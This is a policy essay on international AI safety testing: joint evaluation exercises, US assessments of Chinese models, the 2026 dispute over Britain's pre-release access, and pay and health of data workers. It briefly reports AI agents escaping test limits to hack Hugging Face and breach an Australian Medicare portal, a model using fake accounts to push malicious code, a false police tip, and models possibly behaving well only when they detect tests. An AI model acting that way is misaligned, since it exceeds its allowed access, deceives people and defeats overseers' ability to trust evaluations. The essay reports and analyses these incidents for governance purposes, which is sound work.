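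A fuller guide followed in July, when members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is written for outside evaluators who work for governments or businesses, and much of it addresses problems from the joint tests:

- **Scoring.** Evaluators comparing models should always score the answers in the same way. They may give different models different instructions if the aim is to find the best that each can do.
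- **Improving instructions.** They should try out instructions on one set of questions and report results only from another. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, plus a handful for early exploration.
- **Repeated attempts.** They should run each question several times and say how they combined the results.
- **AI judges.** They should check an AI judge against human decisions on a representative sample.
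- **Records.** They should keep the full logs, with the model's version, provider and settings.

Under these rules, the three teams in the first exercise could still have reported different reading scores, but readers would have known why. The second rule also prevents inflated scores. If evaluators adjust their instructions until a model does well on particular questions, its score on those questions overstates how well it would do on new ones.

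The guide leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break through safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It covers how to get comparable results but excludes their interpretation, even though the 2024 mission statement named shared interpretation as a priority. The Network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

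Some of the open questions went to individual members. The Canadian institute addressed disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, Canada's industry department. The paper recommthe openness about purpose and methods but "selective disclosure" of sensitive material, such as datasets on cyberattacks or biological weapons and techniques for getting past safeguards. This is sensible advice for a public report, but it doesn't settle whether members should share such material with each other in private.

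### What members gained at home

Cooperation gave most members something they would have struggled to produce alone. Japan, South Korea and Kenya got tests in their national languages and comparable results from elsewhere. Canada's work on Cantonese served a domestic community, since Cantonese is one of the ten languages Canadians most often speak at home. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, which brought local experience of phishing and impersonation into an international test set.

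Britain got other governments to use its testing software, Inspect, and Singapore did the same with its own, Moonshot. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office practised running agents on hacking tasks. The office may need that skill when it enforces the AI Act.

The United States gained influence with relatively little testing. It did not take part in the second and third exercises, although the hacking tests used code that CAISI had written. The July 2026 guide builds on a NIST document, and NIST was pleased that the earlier list of agreed practices reflected "many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". This influence fits the instruction CAISI was given to secure American dominance of standards. CAISI and AISI also wrote a joint paper on analysing test records.

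The public gained less, because the members concealed which developers had done badly. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested, one from Mistral in France and one from Google in the United States, but did not say which results belonged to which. In Kiswahili, the two models' rates of acceptable answers differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the category. Kenyan officials may know which model was safer, but a Kenyan business choosing between them can't find out from the published report. The small samples were a reason for caution about ranking the models, but anonymity also spared companies from two member countries embarrassment.

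There were no reported tests of unreleased models, and no exercise covered biological or chemical weapons, a model's ability to escape human control, or the conditions of data workers in Kenya or elsewhere. The hacking tests came closest to a national security concern, but they used public benchmarks and models that anyone could download. Bucknall and colleagues had argued that evaluations were among the hardest areas for geopolitical rivals to work on together, and even these allies kept to less sensitive tests.

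The exercises are good evidence that safety bodies can work together on methods. Staff shared code, found mistakes in each other's set-ups and divided up the languages, and the work continued after the American government changed. The exercises are much weaker evidence that a member would share a finding that threatened its own security or a domestic company's sales, because no member had to make that choice. This cooperation was shallow in the sense used by Downs and colleagues, because publishing the results of a school mathematics test required no government to give up anything it wanted. The members also did not agree on what any of them would do if a model failed.

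### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI's assessments of Chinese models have a more openly national purpose. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of China's frontier models. CAISI has since assessed several open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

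CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the method most clearly. CAISI downloaded the model, which a Beijing company had released on 16 June 2026, and ran it on its own servers. It then used item response theory, a statistical technique that can place models on one scale by estimating their abilities and the difficulty of the tasks together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has a chance of about 91%.

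CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The gap varied greatly between tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
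|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's code engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| School mathematics competition (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |

An evaluator who used only the last two tests would find almost no gap. The estimated lag in months therefore depends a good deal on which tests the evaluator includes, and easy tests tend to make it look smaller.

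The findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused when CAISI gave it tools and asked it to build working attacks. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked it through a planted email, calendar entry or document.

The comparison of safeguards has a weakness, though. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any extra filters the developers run around them. It tested the Chinese models from their published parameters rather than through the developers' online services, which it acknowledged might give different results. Z.ai's service might therefore have stronger safeguards than CAISI found. CAISI's choice is still defensible, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2, run it without outside filters,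 and even remove the model's tendency to refuse.

Several of the tests are also private. CAISI wrote the software-rewriting benchmark itself and keeps it secret, which stops developers from training on the questions but also stops anyone else from repeating the test. The benchmark's result matters commercially, because Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI has a mandate to support American developers, so it has an obvious interest in such a finding. But it also published results that favoured GLM-5.2, which makes it less likely that CAISI chose its conclusions in advance.

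AISI has measured a similar gap, but between open-weight and closed models rather than between countries. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the lag at roughly four to eight months, which is close to CAISI's figures for Chinese models. Both bodies' figures suggest how long it may take for a dangerous skill to become available to anyone with enough computers, but CAISI's also show which country is ahead.

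The two kinds of testing also share tools. CAISI used AISI's Inspect for parts of the GLM-5.2 assessment, so free British software helped the United States assess a rival's model. An open-weight Chinese model would also be easy to test jointly, since every member of the Network can download it and no company from a member country made it. So far, the Network has named only American and French models in its joint tests.

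## The 2026 dispute over foreign access to American models

The Network has reported no joint tests of unreleased models. AISI gets early access to American models through its own arrangements with developers. In 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to such models twice, first through export controls and then by asking companies to withhold them. The request directly targeted AISI, the testing body of a close ally. Few of the people involved have spoken on the record, and much of this account relies on what unnamed officials told reporters.

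### How AISI got its access

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, leading developers agreed to voluntary testing. AISI tells participating developers which flaws it found, and the developers often mention these findings in a system card, the technical document they publish with a new model.

This access was never secure. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the Commons science committee were concerned by reports that AISI could not get some models before release. Even so, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

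The 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States supported this work but didn't guarantee it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as an agreement to share research and model testing. The developers are not parties to it. If the US government asked them to keep a model from AISI, Britain could complain that this went against the spirit of the memorandum but couldn't take the matter to court.

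### Export limits on Mythos and Fable

The first restrictions concerned Anthropic's Mythos models, which are strong at cybersecurity work. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that an early version led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that attackers could use it to attack the financial system. Anthropic gave that version only to selected partners, through a scheme called Project Glasswing.

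In June 2026 the US government placed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. The restrictions effectively banned foreign users from both models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The Commerce Department was concerned that users could get past the models' guardrails. AISI had evidently tested the models already, because Anthropic's system card for them lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found. The ban therefore probably affected foreign companies more than it affected AISI. The government later lifted the ban, but other countries had seen that they could lose access to the best models without warning.

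The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Some of the pressure to reopen access thus came from inside the administration, which seems to fit Putnam's point that senior officials rarely agree on the national interest.

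In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen its own partners through Glasswing, and OpenAI had done so through a similar scheme called Daybreak. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to a repost of CNBC's story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) notes that the White House called participation "voluntary".

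Both accounts may be accurate. The government had just shown that it could ban a company's exports, so a company that agreed to a later request might have been legally free to refuse but felt it had little choice.

### CAISI on the sidelines

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had little say in these decisions. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the restricted model could do, and CAISI seems to have tested it days before it went offline. Transformer found little sign that those tests affected the outcome.

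CAISI had other setbacks that spring. In April the White House removed its new lead, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. That order must have come late in the month, allowed exceptions or ended quickly, because CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

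Transformer was arguing for a stronger CAISI, so it had a reason to emphasise the body's weakness. But it also reported, citing two sources, that CAISI was still testing frontier models and doing research as before. CAISI's influence seems to have shrunk more than its workload. This was still a serious problem for Britain, because the 2024 memorandum linked AISI to a body that wasn't making the decisions. Good relations between the two staffs could do little to change a choice made in the White House.

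### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. In its announcement, the company said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

A week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI. According to Jones, this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release. The Cabinet Office did not comment on the model, saying only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Stan reported, however, that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access.

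At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model, which OpenAI classed as having "critical" cybersecurity capability. So in early September there was apparently no general bar on AISI testing American models with dangerous skills. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some people in Britain nevertheless feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

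On 24 September, Politico reported a broader restriction. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official, also unnamed, told Politico that the White House wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either news outlet.

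The official's claim about existing policy is hard to check. AISI's test of Astra is consistent with it if American testers had already finished testing the model, but nobody has said publicly whether they had.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. After the launch, AISI could presumably test the public versions like any other customer, but it had lost the chance to find flaws before release.

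On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give AISI early access. Trump's representatives and both companies had not replied to Reuters' requests for comment when it published. Reuters described the change as a softer American stance on international safety work, and noted that a new presidential task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents.

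Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was probably longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico found out about it, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI since the beginning of the month.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who stated it openly | What rests on press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
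| June | US restricts exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The Commerce Department raised concerns about guardrails | Who in the administration pushed for the decision |
| July | US reportedly starts choosing who gets new models | Nobody; a White House official denied approving releases | Two unnamed people told CNBC |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 goes only to US organisations | Anthropic, in its announcement | Whether the US government asked for this |
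| 24 September | Request to keep new models from AISI becomes public | Nobody | Unnamed US and British officials described or confirmed it |
| 11 October | Reversal becomes public | Nobody, in the first reports | The Telegraph's account |

### The American case: secure your own systems first

A model that is good at finding flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed those flaws. Giving more organisations early access increases the risk that the model, or a list of the flaws it found, could leak. If American agencies get the model first, they can patch their networks before others learn where the weaknesses are. Trump's executive order of June 2026 had already set out a similar sequence, with an optional head start of up to 30 days for the US government.

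The danger proved real in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

AISI's own testing also carried risks. During one of its evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. It reported that no harm resulted, but an American official could fairly cite the incident as a reason to limit who tests such models. AISI did not publish its account until October, however, so the incident may have played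 no part in the September request. Developers' own tests carry the same risk. In July a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The American case is strongest for Mythos 5.1, which only selected organisations could use, because restricting access limits what attackers can learn. The case is much weaker for the three models launched on 22 September. Once those were on general release, an attacker in any country where the companies sold them could start looking for ways to misuse them, whether or not AISI had seen them first. Withholding them from AISI before launch protected American systems only against a leak from AISI itself.

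The argument also assumes that American testers will use their head start well. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Allies therefore couldn't tell how long a review would take or what it covered. AISI is officially next in line, but if a developer gives the US government a model 30 days before its planned release and the review takes all 30 days, AISI gets no time with the model before the public does.

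### The British case: a second tester finds more

Britain argues that two testers catch flaws that one would miss. Suppose an American body has a 60% chance of finding any given serious flaw and AISI has a 50% chance. If those chances are independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, so adding AISI raises the chance that someone finds the flaw from 60% to 80%. The gain is smaller if the two bodies use the same tools and look in the same places, which is a real possibility because CAISI uses AISI's testing software for some of its work.

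A second tester also helps to estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations, by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. If one body finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, then the second body found 40% of the first body's flaws. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, there are about 8/0.4 = 20 in total. The two bodies have found 14 different flaws between them, so about 6 probably remain. This calculation also assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find, neither of which is quite true. It requires both lists, so the two governments would have to share their results.

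The best evidence comes from the developers' system cards. According to Transformer, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that without AISI the developers would have known about fewer flaws. It is weaker evidence that AISI is the better tester, because AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and CAISI may have reported flaws privately, especially any that bear on national security. The system cards also don't show whether the developers would have found the same flaws a little later.

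A second tester may also interpret the same behaviour differently. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and both found that newer models behaved better. But according to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' ability to tell they were being evaluated. If a model behaves well mainly because it recognises a test, the result is much less reassuring about how it will act elsewhere. A developer has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that credits its training, so it is useful for a tester with no product to sell to examine the same evidence.

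Britain's position is also partly self-interested. In a 2025 plan, the British government estimated that the country's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and certify AI systems, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. AISI's reputation, which rests largely on its early access, probably helps those firms. Britain would have had a commercial reason to ask for access even if its tests added little, though that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

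The two governments' arguments are easier to reconcile than they appear, because the American one concerns who sees dangerous findings first and the British one concerns how many people look for them. AISI could test a model alongside American bodies if it agreed to share cyber findings only with the developer and the US government until American agencies had patched their systems. British systems would stay exposed for longer, but AISI would still have time to find flaws in the model before its release. The White House would have to trust AISI to keep the agreement, and the record of earlier tests gives it some reason to do so.

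### The breach in Australia

Both governments in the September dispute had their own testers. Australia was in a worse position when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

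For about three months, Australian officials had no reason to check what the agent had seen or whether anyone else could get in the same way. The delay did little visible damage, but a similar delay after a more serious breach could leave patients' records exposed for months. Most of the harm would fall on people who had no say over how OpenAI ran or supervised its agent. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the party making the decision.

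Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration, belonged to the Network and was setting up a testing institute, but none of this gave it a right to prompt notice. The task force's October rule on reporting incidents may help American officials find out sooner, but the Australian government would still depend on someone in Washington or at the company to pass the news on.

The breach is evidence of a gap in what governments have promised each other. Their agreements mostly concern research and testing before release, while the Australian government needed a call after something had gone wrong. The breach is not evidence that the White House's policy of reviewing models first hurt Australia, because it happened three months before the request to withhold models from AISI became public, and an AISI test might not have prevented it.

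### How far the case generalises

The events of September 2026 showed that a close alliance, a signed memorandum and three years of useful work did not make AISI's access secure. They also showed that a government can interrupt a partner's testing without passing a law or withdrawing from an agreement, and can restore it just as informally.

The dispute is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The request became public because people spoke to Politico. The record would omit requests that nobody leaked, as well as most of the models that reached AISI without trouble. Someone who knew only about September might think cooperation was failing, but the system cards alone might suggest it was going well.

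It is also unclear why the administration changed its mind. American testers may have finished their review, British diplomats may have persuaded the White House, or the companies may have objected. Officials may also have decided that AISI's findings were worth more than the head start. A similar request is likely with the next powerful model if the administration changed its mind only because the review had ended, but less likely if the White House now values AISI's findings more.

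The effect on safety is also unknown, because nobody can say which flaws AISI would have found in Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models if it had received them earlier, or whether the developers missed any important ones.

### A legal power to demand access

British ministers had considered legislation before the dispute. In January 2025 the government said it would soon consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Six months later, an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That approach works better for products already in use, such as a hospital's diagnostic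 software, than for an unreleased model in California.

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026. In the letter about the Hugging Face hack, Onwurah asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. On 13 October, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four large developers, and finally AISI, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

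In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each. The gaps include the lack of any statutory power to obtain models, any duty to report incidents and any power to halt a deployment.

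In September the White House made a request, which a company can decline. A British law requiring the company to give AISI the model would clearly help in such a dispute, because it would give the company a good reason to decline. The company might find a legal obligation easier to explain in Washington than a free choice to help a foreign government.

The main difficulty is that most of the advanced models come from firms in the United States and China, which the committee acknowledged are beyond Britain's legal reach. Britain could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in the country, much as the EU applies its rules to any developer that offers a general-purpose model there. But Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a condition on British sales would not have applied to it. The US government could also replace its request with an export ban,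 as it did in June. A company could not then obey both governments, and would almost certainly obey the US government because it could stop the company's exports.

Compelling developers to provide models might also damage the cooperation AISI has now. Developers give its staff advice and technical help as well as a model, and a company acting under legal orders might provide only the minimum. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. This risk is a reason to draft a law carefully, perhaps with voluntary testing as the norm and compulsion as a last resort. It is a weaker reason to have no law, since AISI could do little in September when voluntary access was unavailable.

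Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also depend less on early access. It could help British firms become trusted testers, and lead research on problems such as verifying claims about AI systems or tracing what agents have done. They argue that AISI could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. These roles would give AISI useful work during any future interruption to its access. But somebody would still need to test new American models before release, and British firms would have no stronger claim to them than AISI does.

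### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers, countries with some international influence but far less than the United States or China, could also gain leverage by asking for access together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that such countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and urges Britain to help them do so.

An example with invented numbers shows why a coalition's size matters. Suppose a developer would lose 5 by giving foreign testers access, counting staff time and displeasure in Washington, and 3 if it were shut out of the British market. It would do better to refuse if Britain alone threatened to close its market, but to agree if Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU made the same threat and their markets were together worth 12. The coalition could also agree to accept one shared test, which would reduce the developer's loss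 from giving access.

The US government could respond with export controls or tariffs that make compliance harder. It could also offer early access to individual members that leave the coalition. Britain might be the first to accept, because it already has access that most of its potential partners lack. A British minister who had just regained that access after 17 days might be reluctant to risk it again for countries that had never had it. Those countries would know this and might doubt Britain's commitment to a common position.

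Britain could reduce those doubts by giving its partners something useful early on. For example, it could promise to share general test results with every coalition member whenever AISI gets a model before release, while withholding details that would help an attacker. Australia would then get some benefit from AISI's access to American models and have a reason to help defend that access. But AISI would first need the developers' consent, and some of them may already worry about how widely their information is shared.

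### A safety convention through the G20

The most ambitious proposal is an international agreement in 2027, when Britain will chair the G20. The business committee recommended international cooperation and a convention on AI safety, and it issued a call for evidence on how Britain could help secure one.

AISI's directors gave the idea more urgency on 29 November with their four-page letter to the prime minister. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. Though "highly uncertain", they believed capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also said current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times.

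The letter carries weight because the directors who wrote it lead a body that has tested many of these models. It is still an expert judgement about the future, and their stated uncertainty should be taken seriously. The letter also shows that Britain has a domestic use for early access, apart from any help to developers. Without regular access to American models, AISI would find it harder to advise the prime minister about dangers that could reach Britain.

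Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. The official announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), called on countries to agree urgently that people must always keep control of AI. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may reflect better detection or more willingness to report.

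The prime minister proposed four principles, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*:

- **Control.** People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to intervene.
- **Transparency.** Developers should share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how well developers manage risks.
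- **AI for good.** Developers should concentrate powerful models among those who will use them well and keep them from those who would do harm.

The transparency principle addresses the delay in Australia if "quickly" is defined as a number of days and developers must notify the affected country. Independent verification would support AISI's claim to early access only if governments accept foreign experts as independent. An American negotiator could agree to independent verification and still insist that American experts do all of it.

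The fourth principle could even count against Britain, because restricting powerful models to trustworthy users is very close to the reason the US government gave for limiting access to Mythos. If each government decides which users are trustworthy for the companies on its territory, the principle would permit another request like September's. Britain would need some agreed status for the safety bodies of participating countries, such as a right to test a model within a fixed time after the developer's own government gets it.

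Britain cannot secure such terms alone, and Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that it needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus and cannot impose a treaty on a member that objects. The current US administration has opposed even a UN panel that only reviews research, although Reuters reported signs in October that Trump's resistance to binding safety rules was weakening. Burnham also reported that people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had said intervention was needed. Their support might matter more in Washington than a British proposal would.

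A smaller agreement might be easier to reach. Governments could promise to tell one another within, say, 72 hours of learning that an AI system developed in one country had broken into another's public services. Nobody would have to hand over an unreleased model, and American agencies could still review new models first. They would also benefit from the same warning if a Chinese or European agent broke into an American system. The agreement would not affect AISI's early access, but under it the Australian government would have had reason to expect a call in June if American officials had known about the breach.

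## Labour standards for data workers abroad

Data workers usually do part of the work that makes an AI model safe before testers see it, often from outside the developer's own country. Surveys in Kenya suggest that many of these workers earn less than the legal minimum wage in the United States. The American and British safety bodies have no stated duty to look into this, and few laws hold developers responsible for how their contractors treat workers abroad.

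### From the developer to the data worker

AI developers that need large numbers of labelled examples usually contract with an outsourcing company, whose managers supervise staff in an office, or use an online platform, where software assigns tasks and workers earn a fee for each one. They rarely hire labellers directly. Sama, an American outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, has worked for both OpenAI and Meta. Remotasks is a platform owned by Scale AI, another American company.

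*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine et al., 2025) identified 17 data labour companies. Ten were active in Africa, across 43 countries, and they mostly served clients in North America and Europe. Some described their services only as call centres, although workers contracted as customer service representatives also labelled data and screened content. An outsider would find it very hard to trace a finished model back to these workers, who can seldom speak about their work. Of the 63 who told the researchers about problems at work, 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements.

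Two common safety methods depend on this labour. In the first, workers read or watch violent and sexual material and label it, and the developer uses these examples to train a filter that recognises similar material. *Trauma behind the algorithm* (Ryan, 2026) describes how OpenAI hired Kenyan workers through Sama to do this. In the second, workers compare several answers to the same question and choose the safest or most helpful, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer.

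AI systems now do some of this work. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports that other AI models generated about 40% of the text Microsoft used to train Phi-4. But Ryan points out that automated detection still relies on people to label data and make the final decision on flagged content.

Each extra company in the supply chain makes it less clear who is responsible for the workers. A developer can say it doesn't employ them, and the contractor can say its client sets the price and the deadlines. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* argues that weak enforcement in one country can shield technology companies based in another.

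### OpenAI's Kenyan contract and what has changed since

In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an OpenAI contractor, earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text. The US federal minimum wage was $7.25. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, so less than a sixth of the fee went to the worker.

If Sama had paid each labeller $2 more an hour and passed the whole increase on to OpenAI, with other costs unchanged, OpenAI's hourly price would have risen by 16%, from $12.50 to $14.50. The pay of a worker earning $2 an hour would have doubled. That seems affordable for a company with a product as valuable as ChatGPT.

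This sum is too simple, because the $12.50 also had to cover supervisors, quality checkers, offices and taxes. If Sama had one checker for every four labellers and gave the checkers the same rise, each hour of labelling would cost an extra $2.50, or 20%. A contractor that charged a fixed multiple of its wages would raise the price much further. The $12.50 price is 6.25 times a $2 wage, so a $4 wage would mean a price of $25.

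The calculation also leaves out how OpenAI might have reacted. It might have bought fewer hours, moved the work to a cheaper country or automated more of it. Doubling pay would still have raised the workers' total earnings unless their hours fell by half or more, but anyone who lost the job would have been worse off. A $2 rise would not have made the text less disturbing, and shorter shifts and good counselling would have added to the price.

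Workers have since organised. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators working for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Kenya also has a Data Labelers Association, which *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) described as fighting back against continuing low pay.

Pay seems to have changed much less. When Wilson and colleagues surveyed Kenyan data workers in December 2025, the most common answer was $200 to $300 a month. At 40 hours a week, or about 173 hours a month, that is $1.15 to $1.73 an hour. This estimate is rough because it assumes everyone works 40 hours a week, while about half of the respondents worked 40 to 60.

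### Pay and health in recent studies

The most detailed recent evidence comes from small studies. Wilson et al. and Pidoux et al. both used online questionnaires, and nearly all of their respondents were in Kenya. The human rights organisation Equidem interviewed workers in four countries for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), and Brookings gives a count of the psychological harm reported in that survey. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) covers moderators at a single international company.

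| Study | Sample | Pay | Health | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 134 data workers in Kenya | Most often $200–300 a month; national average $540 | 60 saw graphic content daily | Recruited through a workers' collective; no measure of illness |
| Pidoux and colleagues | 81 workers, mostly moderators in Kenya | 47 of 58 earned $500 a month or less; national average $590 | 54 of 63 reported high emotional stress | Recruited through a union; 83% were unemployed |
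| Equidem | 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines | Reports of economic harm, but no average | 60 incidents of psychological harm among 76 workers | Incidents are not diagnoses; the organisation campaigns for reform |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 moderators, 62.5% in Asia | No pay data | 24.4% had moderate to severe distress | One company; no comparison group |

Both Kenyan surveys found low pay, but they are not fully independent. Mophat Okinyi, a former Sama worker and union organiser, co-wrote both papers, and both teams found respondents through workers' organisations. Some people may have answered both questionnaires, and workers with a grievance were probably more likely to respond.

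Spence and DeMarco set out to repeat earlier research in which 34.6% of moderators who answered an anonymous online survey had moderate to severe distress. In the new study, about 80% of one company's moderators took part, and the figure was 24.4%. The earlier survey may have attracted more people who were struggling. However, the new group was also younger, more male and newer to the job, so the recruitment method may explain only part of the difference.

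A rate of 24.4% is still worrying, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the distress the job caused. Comparing moderators within the company gives better evidence. Those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, after the researchers allowed for age, sex, location and time in the job. Only 29% of the moderators in this sample had daily exposure, compared with 45% of the Kenyan workers in Wilson and colleagues' survey. The Kenyans may therefore be at greater risk, though one survey measured exposure to "graphic" content and the other measured exposure to content that people found distressing.

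Wilson and colleagues found no consistent link between data workers' exposure to disturbing material and their pay, even among people with similar hours and experience. This suggests that workers are not accepting the material in return for more money, since those with the most exposure should then earn the most.

The companies dispute part of this account. Meta told Equidem that it requires its contractors to provide trained on-site support around the clock, and OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On-site counselling may not be enough. Spence and DeMarco found that people who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality did markedly worse on every measure. That worry may be common in Kenya, since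 52 of the 63 workers who described their problems to Pidoux and colleagues feared reprisals for speaking up.
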